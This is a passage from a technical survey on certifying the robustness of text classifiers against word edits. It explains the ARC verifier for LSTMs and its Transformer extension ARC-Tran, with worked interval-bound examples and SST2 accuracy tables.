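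| Attacks only (PGD) | 88.7 | about 0 | 78.7 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| IBP+Backward | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |

For small perturbations, MTL-IBP beat IBP by 11.3 points in normal accuracy and 8.4 points in certified accuracy. For larger perturbations, it was still 5.8 points better in normal accuracy, but its certified accuracy was almost the same as IBP's. Much of the advantage previously reported for newer methods at large perturbations came from comparing them with weak baselines.

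The "about 0" entries mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The attack-trained networks may still be robust. At 2/255, the one in the table withstood a strong attack on 72.4% of images, compared with 67.7% for MTL-IBP, but nobody could prove its robustness in a practical amount of time.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. Researchers are still working out how to compare these methods fairly. De Palma and colleagues tuned their main results on the evaluation data, which they say seems to be standard practice. This can make results look better than they would on new data. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective tuning, which looks for settings that balance several goals, such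 as normal and certified accuracy.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images in which every pixel can change slightly, with much less from text. Xie and Alanwar were still using standard IBP training in their 2026 experiments with synonym substitution. *S-GBT* (2026) instead limits how quickly a model's output can grow as its input changes. It reports 90.7% certified accuracy against word substitutions on a Yahoo data set, about 23.4% better than an earlier method of the same kind.

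The gains from SABR and MTL-IBP may not carry over fully to text models. Their best results depend on branch-and-bound, which works well on these image networks because a ReLU splits into two exactly linear cases. The products and softmax in a Transformer, and the gates in an LSTM, have no such split. A text model may therefore need to be verified with much simpler bounds, in which case training can tolerate less looseness in those bounds.

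## How can a verifier cover insertions and deletions without listing every text?

A box around each position works only while every word stays in its place, and a deletion or insertion moves all the words after it. Take the review "the plot never drags", and suppose the only permitted change is to delete "the". There are just two texts, but every position now has two possible contents:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
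|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the | plot | never | drags |
| "the" deleted | plot | never | drags | blank |

A verifier that draws a box around each column lets the columns vary independently, so it covers 16 combinations. One of them is "the plot drags drags", which omits "never" and so turns praise into a complaint. The verifier cannot certify the review unless the network also classifies this text as positive. In a forty-word review, the same single deletion would turn two real texts into 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. The boxes would also be large, because neighbouring words seldom have similar embeddings.

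ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which Zhang and colleagues designed for LSTMs in 2021, processes text in the order the network reads it. It tracks how many edits have been made so far rather than which words might appear at each position. This lets it reuse computation for texts that begin the same way and merge texts that have had the same edits.

### The LSTM cell

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries two vectors forward, a hidden state h and a cell state c, which works as a longer-term memory. From the next token's embedding and the current h, the network computes three gates, f, a and o, with entries between 0 and 1, and a vector g of new content with entries between −1 and 1. The update, coordinate by coordinate, is:

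c′ = f·c + a·g

h′ = o·tanh(c′)

The gate f controls how much of the old memory remains, a controls how much new content enters, and o controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. From here on, h stands for the memory and hidden-state vectors together, which the ARC paper calls the state. LSTM(z, h) is the state after the network starts from h and reads the tokens z. The network starts every text from h₀, which is all zeros.

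The network's later computations depend on the earlier tokens only through the state, so two texts that reach the same state and continue with the same words must get the same scores.

Interval bound propagation already covers every operation in the cell, and ARC reuses the rules that Jia and colleagues derived for LSTMs in 2019.

### Sharing prefixes

Many texts in a perturbation space begin with the same words. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" share the prefix "to the", so a verifier can compute the state after "to the" once and use it for both, which is called memoisation. It is difficult to find out which texts share a prefix without first listing them.

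Zhang and colleagues solve this by grouping states under three labels. H(S, i, j) is the set of states the LSTM can be in when:

- the rules have consumed the first j tokens of the original text,
- the LSTM has read i tokens of the perturbed text, and
- the text has used exactly the edits in S.

The budgets in a specification are upper limits, but the numbers in H are exact. If the specification allows up to two deletions, ARC keeps separate sets for zero, one and two deletions.

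Suppose rule Tₖ matches sₖ tokens and writes tₖ tokens. A stop-word deletion has s = 1 and t = 0, and a duplication has s = 1 and t = 2. Write S − Tₖ for S with one fewer use of that rule. The recurrence is then:

H(S, i, j) = { LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h ∈ H(S, i−1, j−1) } ∪ ⋃ₖ { LSTM(z, h) : z ∈ replaceₖ(xₐ…xⱼ), h ∈ H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ) }

Here a = j − sₖ + 1, and the union runs over the rules that match the tokens xₐ…xⱼ. The part before the union sign covers texts that leave the last original token unchanged, where the LSTM reads that token from a state one step back in both texts. The part after it covers texts in which a rule has replaced the last sₖ original tokens, where the LSTM reads the replacement from a state that comes before all of those tokens and has one more edit left to use.

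The last token either stays unchanged or belongs to exactly one replaced stretch, because two rules may never touch the same token. If one rule could rewrite another rule's output, other cases would be possible.

In the earlier example, "to the movie", the rules allow at most one deletion of "to" or "the" and at most one replacement of "movie" by "film" or "movies". ARC computes H({delete}, 1, 2) from the one-word texts that "to the" can become with exactly one deletion. If "the" stays, the deletion has already removed "to", so the LSTM reads "the" from h₀. If the rule deletes "the", the replacement is empty and the state after "to" carries over unchanged. The set therefore contains two states, one after "the" and one after "to".

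Running the LSTM on all nine strings from scratch takes 21 steps, one for each word. The nine strings have only 12 distinct prefixes, so memoisation reduces this to 12 steps. Longer texts still have too many states. With exactly four deletions among twenty stop words, one set H can contain 4,845 states.

### Merging states into boxes

ARC therefore replaces each set of states with a single box. This changes the recurrence in two places. The possible replacements z become one box around their embeddings for each token they write, and each union becomes a join, the smallest box that contains both of the boxes being combined. In one dimension:

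join of [l, u] and [l′, u′] = [min(l, l′), max(u, u′)]

In a toy network whose state is a single number, each new state is half the old state plus the next word's embedding. The embeddings are 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 1.2 for "film" and 0.9 for "movies". Starting from 0, the state is 0.2 after "to" and 0.5 after "to the". In H({delete}, 1, 2), the state is 0.4 if "the" remains and 0.2 if "to" remains. The join of these states is the interval [0.2, 0.4], which includes 0.3 even though no text produces it.

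The last word gives four groups of final states:

| Edits used | Set | Texts | How ARC computes the box | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(∅, 3, 3) | to the movie | 0.25 + 1.0 | [1.25, 1.25] |
| One deletion | H({delete}, 2, 3) | the movie, to movie | [0.1, 0.2] + 1.0 | [1.10, 1.20] |
| One substitution | H({substitute}, 3, 3) | to the film, to the movies | 0.25 + [0.9, 1.2] | [1.15, 1.45] |
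| One of each | H({delete, substitute}, 2, 3) | the film, the movies, to film, to movies | [0.1, 0.2] + [0.9, 1.2] | [1.00, 1.40] |

Computing these boxes took seven network steps on intervals, compared with 12 ordinary steps for memoisation alone. A final join gives [1.00, 1.45], which ARC passes through the remaining layers to bound the loss.

The ends of this interval are exact, since "to movies" gives 1.00 and "to the film" gives 1.45, but the interval also includes the states between 1.30 and 1.40, which none of the nine texts produces. If the remaining layers chose the wrong label only for states between 1.32 and 1.38, the network would be right on all nine texts, but ARC could not certify it. Such gaps can be much wider. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12], most of which lies in neither original interval.

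With more coordinates, a join also mixes coordinates from different texts, as the boxes around synonyms do.

ARC could save more steps by merging the groups earlier, but it could then no longer track how many edits each text has used. If it merged the state after "to the" with the states that have already used the deletion, it would have to either allow or forbid a deletion at the next stop word for all of them. Allowing it would include texts that exceed the budget, which loosens the bound, while forbidding it would leave out permitted texts, which makes the bound wrong.

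### Why the bound is valid

The proof works through the text from left to right. The only initial state is h₀, which its box contains. Now assume that every earlier box contains all the states it should, and take any real state in H(S, i, j). By the recurrence, the LSTM reached it from a real earlier state by reading either the original token or a permitted replacement. That earlier state lies in its box by assumption, and the tokens' embeddings lie in theirs. The interval version of the LSTM therefore returns a box that contains the new state, and the state remains inside when that box is joined with others.

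So the last box contains the final state of every text in S(x), and a negative bound on the loss over that box is a certificate.

Software errors that only add texts to the set being covered do not invalidate certificates. In a 2024 correction, Zhang reports that the original duplication code covered some texts with three duplications when the budget was two. Covering these extra texts made certification harder than necessary, so the code certified fewer texts than it could have.

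### What it costs

Each rule changes the length of the text by a fixed amount, so the number of tokens read follows from the other two labels:

i = j + Σₖ (tₖ − sₖ) · (number of times Tₖ was used)

With one deletion, for instance, i is always j − 1. ARC therefore needs at most one box for each position j in the original text and each exact combination of edits. A rule with budget δₖ can be used 0, 1, …, δₖ times, so there are (δ₁ + 1)(δ₂ + 1)…(δₙ + 1) combinations. Each box takes one LSTM step for an untouched token and a short run of steps for each of the n rules that might have ended there. For a text of length L, the total is roughly:

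L · (n + 1) · (δ₁ + 1)(δ₂ + 1)…(δₙ + 1)

Zhang and colleagues state the cost as proportional to L · n · δ₁δ₂…δₙ. This expression has the same form but understates the growth when many budgets are 1. For ten rules with a budget of 1 each, the product of the budgets is 1, but the rules allow 1,024 combinations.

| Specification | Combinations of edits |
|---|---|
| Two rules, budget 2 each | 9 |
| Two rules, budget 5 each | 36 |
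| Film-review rules: four with budget 1, synonyms with budget 2 | 48 |
| Ten rules, budget 1 each | 1,024 |
| Ten rules, budget 2 each | 59,049 |

Larger budgets add little computation when there are few rules. Five duplications and five synonym swaps can turn one SST2 sentence into 10¹⁰ strings, but ARC needs only 36 boxes per position to cover them. Certifying the whole SST2 test set on one graphics card took 3.6 minutes on average for budgets from one to five. Adding rules increases the computation more, because each rule at least doubles the number of combinations. A user can sometimes merge rules that match the same number of tokens and write the same number, but the merged rules must share a budget.

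The bound also loses precision on long texts, because the boxes pass through one more LSTM step for every word. The same problem appeared with *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for networks that read text in images. As the permitted perturbation grew, the share of certified examples fell faster for models that produce characters with an LSTM than for a Transformer that predicts all characters in parallel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ARC could replace boxes with zonotopes, which are tighter. But two zonotopes generally have no single smallest zonotope around them, so the join would need its own approximation.

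In practice, ARC depends on certified training with its own bound to keep the boxes small. Part of the usual warm-up is to widen the synonym boxes gradually, which isn't possible for deletions because they have no radius. For a specification with only deletions and duplications, Zhang and colleagues increased only the weight of the certified loss, over the first 16 passes through SST2.

### The earlier method for substitution budgets

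In 2020, Xu and colleagues used dynamic programming with the same structure to limit substitutions. Their g(i, j) covers the first i words with j of them replaced. It corresponds to ARC's set H({j substitutions}, i, i), because substitution never changes the length. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the earlier method as a special case of ARC.

Each g(i, j) is a single number, a partial sum of a linear bound already computed for the entire network. ARC instead runs the network as it fills its table and stores a box of states in each cell, so the two methods can give different bounds even on substitutions. The linear bound can cancel shared variables, but the ranges it uses inside the network may ignore the budget, while ARC applies the budget at every step of the LSTM.

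The linear bound also gives each position its own coefficients. After a deletion, the next word shifts to a different position and takes that position's coefficients, and the inner ranges no longer describe the words at their positions. Adding another case to the earlier table's minimum is therefore not enough to handle deletions.

### Reading in both directions, and reading trees

A bidirectional LSTM, or Bi-LSTM, combines one LSTM that reads the text forwards with another that reads it backwards. ARC handles the backward one by reversing the text and the rules. For example, a rule that replaces "this is" with "it 's" becomes a rule that replaces "is this" with "'s it". ARC runs once in each direction. The two final boxes are independent, so together they also include pairs that combine the forward state of one text with the backward state of another.

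A Tree-LSTM reads a sentence's parse tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. It computes a state for each word, then merges the states of two neighbouring phrases until it reaches the root. There is no longer a single prefix, so ARC has to consider every way of dividing the edits between the two branches. If v has the branches v₁ and v₂, the basic rule is:

H(S, v) = ⋃ { Tree(h, g) : h ∈ H(S′, v₁), g ∈ H(S − S′, v₂) }, over all S′ contained in S

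If there are exactly two deletions, both may be in the left branch, both in the right, or one in each. With two rules and a budget of two each, there are nine combinations of how many times each rule is used, and these can be divided between the branches in a total of 36 ways at every merge. In general, the computation grows with the square of the product of the budgets.

Substitution changes the word at a leaf, and duplication replaces the leaf with a small branch that holds two copies. Deletion is more complicated because the deleted word's neighbour in the tree moves up to take the parent's place, and a phrase made up entirely of stop words can disappear if the budget is large enough. Zhang and colleagues derived separate equations for these three changes, whereas the version for ordinary LSTMs works with any rule that fits the match-and-replace format.

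### States in the middle of an edit

So far, the classifier has used only the final state, but some models use every hidden state. For example, the Bi-LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained on film reviews averages the states at all positions. To bound this average, a verifier needs a box for the state after each output token.

Joining all the sets H(S, i, j) with the same i can miss states. Suppose the text is "to the" and one rule may swap two adjacent words. The perturbed texts are "to the" and "the to", so the first word read can be either "to" or "the". H contains the state after "to", in H(∅, 1, 1), but not the state after "the". After "the", the swap has consumed two original words but written only one, and H includes an edit only once it is complete.

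The toy network shows the damage:

| | State after word 1 | State after word 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "the to" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Bounds from H | [0.2, 0.2] | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.30, 0.35] |
| Bounds from G | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.30, 0.45] |

The bounds from H exclude 0.40, the true average for "the to", so a verifier that used them could certify a network that fails on that text.

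Zhang and colleagues therefore define a second family of sets, G(S, i, j), which also includes states where the last edit is only partly written. If a rule writes tₖ tokens, ARC starts from the states just before the edit and reads the first token of each replacement, then the first two, and so on up to tₖ. In the example, G({swap}, 1, 2) contains the missing state after "the". Joining G(S, i, j) over all S and j gives a valid box for position i.

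The extra sets are needed for swaps and for rules that rewrite whole phrases, such as "this is" to "it 's". A deletion or a one-word substitution has no intermediate state. A duplication has one, but after the first copy the LSTM is in the same state as if the word had not been duplicated, so H already contains it. Computing G multiplies the bound on ARC's computation by the length of the longest replacement, which is two for a swap. An attention layer also reads the states at many positions, so a verifier for attention has to include the states from these half-finished edits as well.

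## How was the method carried over to a Transformer?

ARC works on LSTMs because each new state depends only on the previous state and the next token. An attention layer instead uses all the earlier tokens at once. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to decoder-only Transformers with ARC-Tran. A verifier can still work from left to right in these models because no position attends to later ones. The extension was difficult because deletions and insertions change the positions of later words, and because attention needs the keys and values of every earlier word.

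### Words that change position

The embedding of the original text's j-th token is tⱼ, and the vector that encodes position i is pᵢ. The network normally receives tᵢ + pᵢ at position i, which is correct as long as no word moves.

Now take the text "to the" and allow one deletion. If the rule deletes "to", then "the" becomes the first word, and the network receives t₂ + p₁. A verifier that reused the original sum for "the", t₂ + p₂, would be computing bounds for an input that the network never receives. ARC-Tran therefore gives each embedding two indices, one for the token and one for its new position:

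e(i, j) = tⱼ + pᵢ

After one deletion, the first word the network reads is either "to", with embedding e(1, 1), or "the", with embedding e(1, 2). Suppose the token embeddings are 0.2 for "to" and 0.4 for "the", as in the earlier toy network, and the position vectors are p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0:

| Embedding used for "the" | Input for "to" | Input for "the" | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(1, 2) = t₂ + p₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 | [0.5, 0.7] |
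| Original sum, t₂ + p₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | [0.4, 0.5] |

The second box leaves out 0.7, the real input after "to" is gone. A verifier that used it could issue a false certificate.

This correction adds almost no overhead. ARC already labels its sets of states with i and j, and the edits made so far determine the difference between the two. Each set therefore needs only one position vector, so the boxes get no wider. Longer replacements work the same way. If a rule doubles "to", the network receives "to to the" with the embeddings e(1, 1), e(2, 1) and e(3, 2).

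### Why storing every earlier word is too loose

The simplest way to fit attention into ARC is to treat the list of all keys and values so far as the state. This list grows with the text, so memory use increases by a factor of the text's length. The boxes also no longer reflect the perturbation budget.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the text "A B", where "A" has the synonym "a", "B" has the synonym "b", and only one substitution is allowed. Suppose every original word has the key 0 and every synonym has the key 1. The two texts with exactly one substitution have these lists of keys:

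| Text | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| a B | 1 | 0 |
| A b | 0 | 1 |
| Box around both | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The box also contains the list (1, 1), which belongs to "a b", a text with two substitutions. In a longer text, the box would allow a synonym at every position, so a budget of one would hardly restrict anything.

ARC could avoid some of this mixing by keeping separate boxes for different recent histories. Zhang considers recording the previous k transformations instead of only the last one, but this multiplies the running time by the text's length to the power k − 1. ARC-Tran replaces the growing list with a summary of fixed size.

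### Attention as two running quantities

Write sᵢ = qₙ·kᵢ for the score of token i. ARC-Tran reads the tokens in order and keeps two quantities. The first, g, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials so far:

g₁ = s₁

gᵢ = ln(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ))

The second, f, is the weighted average of the values so far:

f₁ = v₁

fᵢ = σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)·vᵢ + σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ)·fᵢ₋₁

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. The two sigmoids add to 1, so each step takes a weighted average of the new value and the old average.

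The proof that fₙ equals the output of attention is by induction. First, exp(gᵢ) is the sum of exp(s₁), …, exp(sᵢ). This is true for i = 1, and each step adds the next exponential. It follows that:

σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) = exp(sᵢ)/exp(gᵢ)

σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ) = exp(gᵢ₋₁)/exp(gᵢ)

The first of these is the softmax weight of token i among the first i tokens. Now suppose that fᵢ₋₁ is already the correct average of the first i − 1 values:

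fᵢ₋₁ = (exp(s₁)v₁ + … + exp(sᵢ₋₁)vᵢ₋₁)/exp(gᵢ₋₁)

Multiplying fᵢ₋₁ by exp(gᵢ₋₁)/exp(gᵢ) replaces the old denominator with the new one. Adding exp(sᵢ)vᵢ/exp(gᵢ) then gives the correct average of the first i values. Since f₁ = v₁ is correct for a single token, every later f is correct too.

For example, take the scores 0, ln 2 and 0 and the values 1, 4 and 7:

| Token | Score | Value | g | Weight of new value | f |
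|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ln 2 | 4 | ln 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 · 4 + 1/3 · 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | ln 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 · 7 + 3/4 · 3 = 4 |

Ordinary softmax gives the three tokens weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average is 0.25 + 2 + 1.75 = 4.

Software needs a different formula for g, because the exponential of a large score exceeds the largest number a computer can store. Zhang and colleagues compute the same quantity as:

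gᵢ = max(gᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + ln(1 + exp(−|gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ|))

If gᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ are both 1,000, this gives 1,000 + ln 2 without ever computing exp(1,000).

The verifier can now store a box around g and f for each combination of edits, as ARC does for an LSTM's state. In the "A B" example, if the query is 1, the scores equal the keys. Both "a B" and "A b" then have g = ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, so the interval for g is a single point. A box around the lists of keys would instead give [0.69, 1.69], whose upper end comes from "a b". The two texts will usually have different values of g, but ARC never adds a second synonym to a state that has already used the budget.

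### Bounding each step

The interval for g is easy to compute because gᵢ increases with both gᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ. The lowest value of gᵢ comes from their two lower bounds, and the highest from their two upper bounds.

The formula for f multiplies the new value by the weight w = σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) and the old average by 1 − w. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights as unrelated. If the new value v and the old average f are both exactly 1, and w lies in [0.4, 0.6], the new average must be 1, but the plain formula gives [0.4, 0.6] + [0.4, 0.6] = [0.8, 1.2].

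Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the step so that the weight appears only once. They do this in two ways:

new average = (v − f)·w + f

new average = v + (f − v)·(1 − w)

When v and f are both 1, their difference is 0, and each formula gives exactly 1. The first formula uses f twice and the second uses v twice, so each gives a loose interval when the quantity it repeats is uncertain. For example, if v is exactly 2 and f lies in [0, 1], the first formula gives [0.4, 2.2] and the second gives the true range, [0.8, 1.6]. The true result lies in both intervals, so the verifier can use their intersection.

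The rewriting can make the bounds much tighter. In the earlier example with two scores in [0, 1] and values of 10 and 12, bounding the softmax weights separately gave [5.92, 16.08]. The first formula gives 10 + 2w with w between 0.269 and 0.731, so the result is [10.54, 11.46], which is the exact range.

The intersection is not always the tightest bound, though. Suppose v is in [2, 3], f is in [0, 1] and w is again in [0.4, 0.6]:

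| Method | Bounds on the new average |
|---|---|
| Plain formula | [0.8, 2.4] |
| First rewritten formula | [0.4, 2.8] |
| Second rewritten formula | [0.2, 2.6] |
| Intersection of the two rewritten formulas | [0.4, 2.6] |
| Exact | [0.8, 2.2] |

Here the plain formula gives a tighter range than the intersection. A verifier could intersect all three ranges, or compute the exact range directly. The new average rises with both v and f, so its highest value occurs when both are at their upper ends and w is at one end of its interval. Trying both ends of w gives 2.2 and 1.8, so the upper bound is 2.2. The lower bound works the same way.

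Even this range is exact only if w, v and f can vary independently, but in the network they depend on the same words. Zhang suggests replacing intervals with zonotopes, which could capture the constraint that the two weights add up to 1.

### Is a one-layer decoder really a recurrent network?

The title of the ARC-Tran paper equates a one-layer decoder-only Transformer with a two-layer recurrent network, whose layers are g and f. Zhang's thesis describes them as two recurrent networks interacting in parallel. This is perhaps more accurate, because fᵢ uses gᵢ₋₁ and not gᵢ, so both can update at the same time.

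The equivalence holds for one given query. Every score sᵢ = qₙ·kᵢ contains qₙ, the query of the last token, so the recurrence can't process the first word until the last token is known. An LSTM can process each word without knowing the later ones, so when a word is added to the text, it just takes one more step from its current state. The attention recurrence has to start again with the new word's query.

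*Attention as an RNN* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) also expresses attention for a given query as a recurrence, and it states this limitation explicitly. It describes a Transformer as adding, for each new token, a recurrent network that must process all the preceding tokens. Computing the attention output at every position of a 20-word text this way would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, compared with 20 for an LSTM.

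The query is also uncertain for a verifier, because the rules may change the last word or its position. In the earlier example, "to the movie", the last word can be "movie", "film" or "movies", in position 2 or 3, which gives six possible queries.

One sound approach is to draw a single box around all the possible queries and use it throughout the recurrence, but this brings back some of the mixing that the recurrence was meant to avoid. In the "A B" example, the box would combine the keys and values of "a B" with the query of "b", although no permitted text contains both "a" and "b". The query also appears in every score, and interval arithmetic would let it take a different value in each one.

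Alternatively, the verifier can fill a separate table for each possible query and read only the final states that match it. This preserves the budgets but multiplies the computation by the number of queries. If every text ended with the same marker, only the marker's position could vary, and two permitted duplications would give just three queries.

A different kind of attention would remove the problem. Feng and colleagues propose a module called Aaren, in which the query is a learned parameter rather than computed from a token, so no edit to the text can change it. One recurrence gives the output at every position. Aaren performed about as well as a Transformer on 38 data sets for reinforcement learning, event forecasting and time series. The experiments compared performance and computing resources, not robustness, but the design looks well suited to ARC.

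Ordinary attention can also have a state that doesn't depend on the query, but an exact version needs infinitely many running sums. The exponential of a score s is 1 + s + s²/2 + …, and in each term the query can be taken outside the sum over tokens. For instance, the terms in s need only a running sum of products of keys and values. *On the Expressiveness of SoftMax Attention* (2025) derives a full recurrent form of softmax attention and identifies linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, as the first-order approximation of its numerator.

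### What a second layer would require

Large Transformers have many attention layers. A second layer computes its keys and values from the first layer's outputs h₁, …, hₙ, so the verifier needs all of these outputs, not just the last. Each output requires a separate attention calculation with its own query. With three tokens, the first layer needs recurrences of one, two and three steps, and the second layer then needs another three steps to compute its last output.

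A verifier could fill a separate table for every position, bound each first-layer output, and run the second layer's recurrence over those bounds. The number of tables would grow with the length of the text. The bounds would also be looser, because they might combine outputs from different perturbed texts, such as h₁ from a text in which the first word has changed and h₂ from one in which it has not.

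The second layer's query is another difficulty. In the first layer, the query depends only on the last token and its position, so a verifier can list the possible queries. In the second layer, it depends on hₙ, which can differ for every text in the perturbation space. Listing these values would mean listing the texts again, so the verifier would have to use a box. A valid bound for two layers may still be possible, but the recurrence loses most of its advantages there.

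### Online softmax and FlashAttention

The idea of computing softmax in a single running pass is older than ARC-Tran. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, wanted to reduce the number of times a graphics card has to read and write each number. They keep the largest score so far, m, and a sum d of exponentials measured relative to it:

mᵢ = max(mᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁·exp(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) + exp(sᵢ − mᵢ)

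Whenever the maximum rises, the first term rescales the old sum. ARC-Tran combines m and d into a single quantity, g = m + ln d.

To get the output of attention, Feng and colleagues add a third quantity, a, which is the sum of the values with the same exponentials as weights. The average is then a/d. On the scores and values from the earlier example, the methods agree at every step:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
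|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| d | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| g = m + ln d | 0 | ln 3 | ln 4 |
| a | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| f = a/d | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Softmax still requires a second pass, because each weight depends on the final sum. Attention needs only the weighted average, which the computer can calculate in one pass by rescaling it along the way. Course notes from the University of Washington present this as the step from online softmax to FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on graphics cards.

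ARC-Tran's contribution is therefore mainly its use of the identity in verification, where the form of the equation matters. a/d and f are equal for ordinary numbers, but can be very different for intervals. In the earlier example, the two scores are in [0, 1] and the values are 10 and 12. If the exponentials are summed without subtracting the maximum, the numerator lies in [22, 59.8] and the denominator in [2, 5.44], so dividing the intervals gives [4.0, 29.9]. ARC-Tran's recurrence gives [10.54, 11.46].

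The older methods have an advantage in speed. Milakov and Gimelshein's method can split the scores into groups, process them in parallel, and combine the results in any order. ARC-Tran's g and f would allow this too, but a verifier would have to account for every way of dividing the edits among the groups, as ARC does for the branches of a Tree-LSTM. Edits in one group would also shift the positions of the words in later groups.

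### The prototype and its limits

Zhang and colleagues tested a model with one attention layer, which has two heads. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and therefore its own g and f. The prototype implements two rules, word duplication and synonym substitution, and both were tested on SST2. It does not implement deletion. The equations cover deletion, but the experiments provide no evidence of how tight its bounds would be.

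The model also leaves out layer normalisation. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a standard Transformer layer normalises twice, before or after its attention and feed-forward parts. Some theoretical analyses omit this step for simplicity. ARC-Tran's simplification goes further than that of the Transformer verifiers described earlier, which often remove only the division by the standard deviation.

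Normalisation before the first attention layer should be fairly easy to add because it acts on one embedding at a time, so a verifier could compute it exactly for every permitted word and position. Normalisation after attention is harder because the verifier has only an interval for each coordinate. If the possible standard deviations include values close to zero, dividing by them can make the bounds extremely wide. Zhang leaves normalisation to future work.

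Zhang notes that ARC-Tran's calculation is also much slower than ordinary attention. A graphics card can compute ordinary attention with a few large matrix multiplications, but ARC-Tran has to update g and f one token at a time. The rewritten form is needed only to compute bounds, so a trained model can still make predictions with ordinary attention.

ARC-Tran was also not designed for bidirectional Transformers such as BERT, in which every position attends to the words both before and after it. Zhang argues that ARC cannot be extended to them because their loop-like dependencies prevent it from processing the text in order. This is a serious obstacle for models with several layers, where even the first word's state depends on the last word, but it seems less serious for a single layer. If a single-layer bidirectional model classifies a text from a fixed marker at the start, its output is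 one weighted average over all the tokens. The recurrence for g and f still applies, and the marker's query is the same for every perturbed text.

In the thesis, Zhang calls the Transformer results preliminary and hopes to apply the approach to language models for code. As of December 2026, searches by title find no published work that extends or criticises ARC-Tran, though they could miss a paper that builds on the method under another name. Research on the recurrent view of attention has continued for other purposes. For example, *Sequential Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2026) describes a broad class of models that can process a sequence either in parallel or one token at a time. Some of them, including state space models, need only a fixed amount of memory when run sequentially. ARC needs a fixed-size state, so these models may be easier to certify against insertions and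 deletions than a Transformer with many layers.

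## How do the resulting models compare with those trained by earlier methods?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on SST2 in four ways and tested each version against up to two duplicated words and up to two synonym substitutions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Normal | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90 | 63.32 | 9.06 |
| Random augmentation | 80.51 | 67.33 | 8.95 |
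| HotFlip | 79.79 | 71.22 | 14.22 |
| ARC-Tran | 79.19 | 72.71 | 64.80 |

ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy by 50.6 points over HotFlip training but exhaustive accuracy by only 1.5, so most of the gain is in what the verifier can prove. The HotFlip-trained network was already right on every variant for 71.2% of sentences, but the verifier could prove this for only 14.2% of sentences. ARC-Tran narrowed this gap from 57.0 points to 7.9. Its normal accuracy was only 0.7 points below that of normal training.

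The SST2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so the exhaustive figures correspond to 1,297 sentences for HotFlip training and 1,324 for ARC-Tran, a net difference of 27. Presumably some sentences are robust only under HotFlip training and others only under ARC-Tran. If there are n such sentences in total, each equally likely to favour either method, the net difference has a standard deviation of √n. The lead of 27 exceeds two standard deviations only if n is below about 180, a tenth of the test set. Zhang and colleagues do not report n. The lead in certified accuracy is 921 sentences, which is far too many to be due to chance.

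Random choices during training also affect the results, and the experiment reports only one run per method. In 2020, Xu and colleagues trained small one-layer Transformers on SST2 against synonym substitutions, with five runs per method. The standard deviation of certified accuracy between runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points for these Transformers and 1.4 to 1.7 points for LSTMs. If exhaustive accuracy is as stable as certified accuracy was for those Transformers, a lead of 1.5 points is probably real, but nobody has measured how much exhaustive accuracy varies between runs of HotFlip training.

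### Recurrent networks

The ARC experiments from 2021 compare the same four kinds of training on more networks and rules. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs on SST2, and Tree-LSTMs on SST, which has parse trees and five labels instead of two. Every rule had a budget of two. The results, in percent, were:

| Network and rules | Exhaustive: normal | Exhaustive: random | Exhaustive: HotFlip | Exhaustive: ARC | Certified: HotFlip | Certified: ARC |
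|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: delete, synonyms | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 4.3 | 72.5 |
| LSTM: duplicate, synonyms | 55.1 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| LSTM: delete, duplicate | 65.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Bi-LSTM: delete, synonyms | 68.0 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 9.2 | 70.9 |
| Bi-LSTM: duplicate, synonyms | 56.1 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 0.1 | 59.8 |
| Bi-LSTM: delete, duplicate | 65.5 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
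| Tree-LSTM: delete, synonyms | 33.8 | 36.4 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 30.9 |
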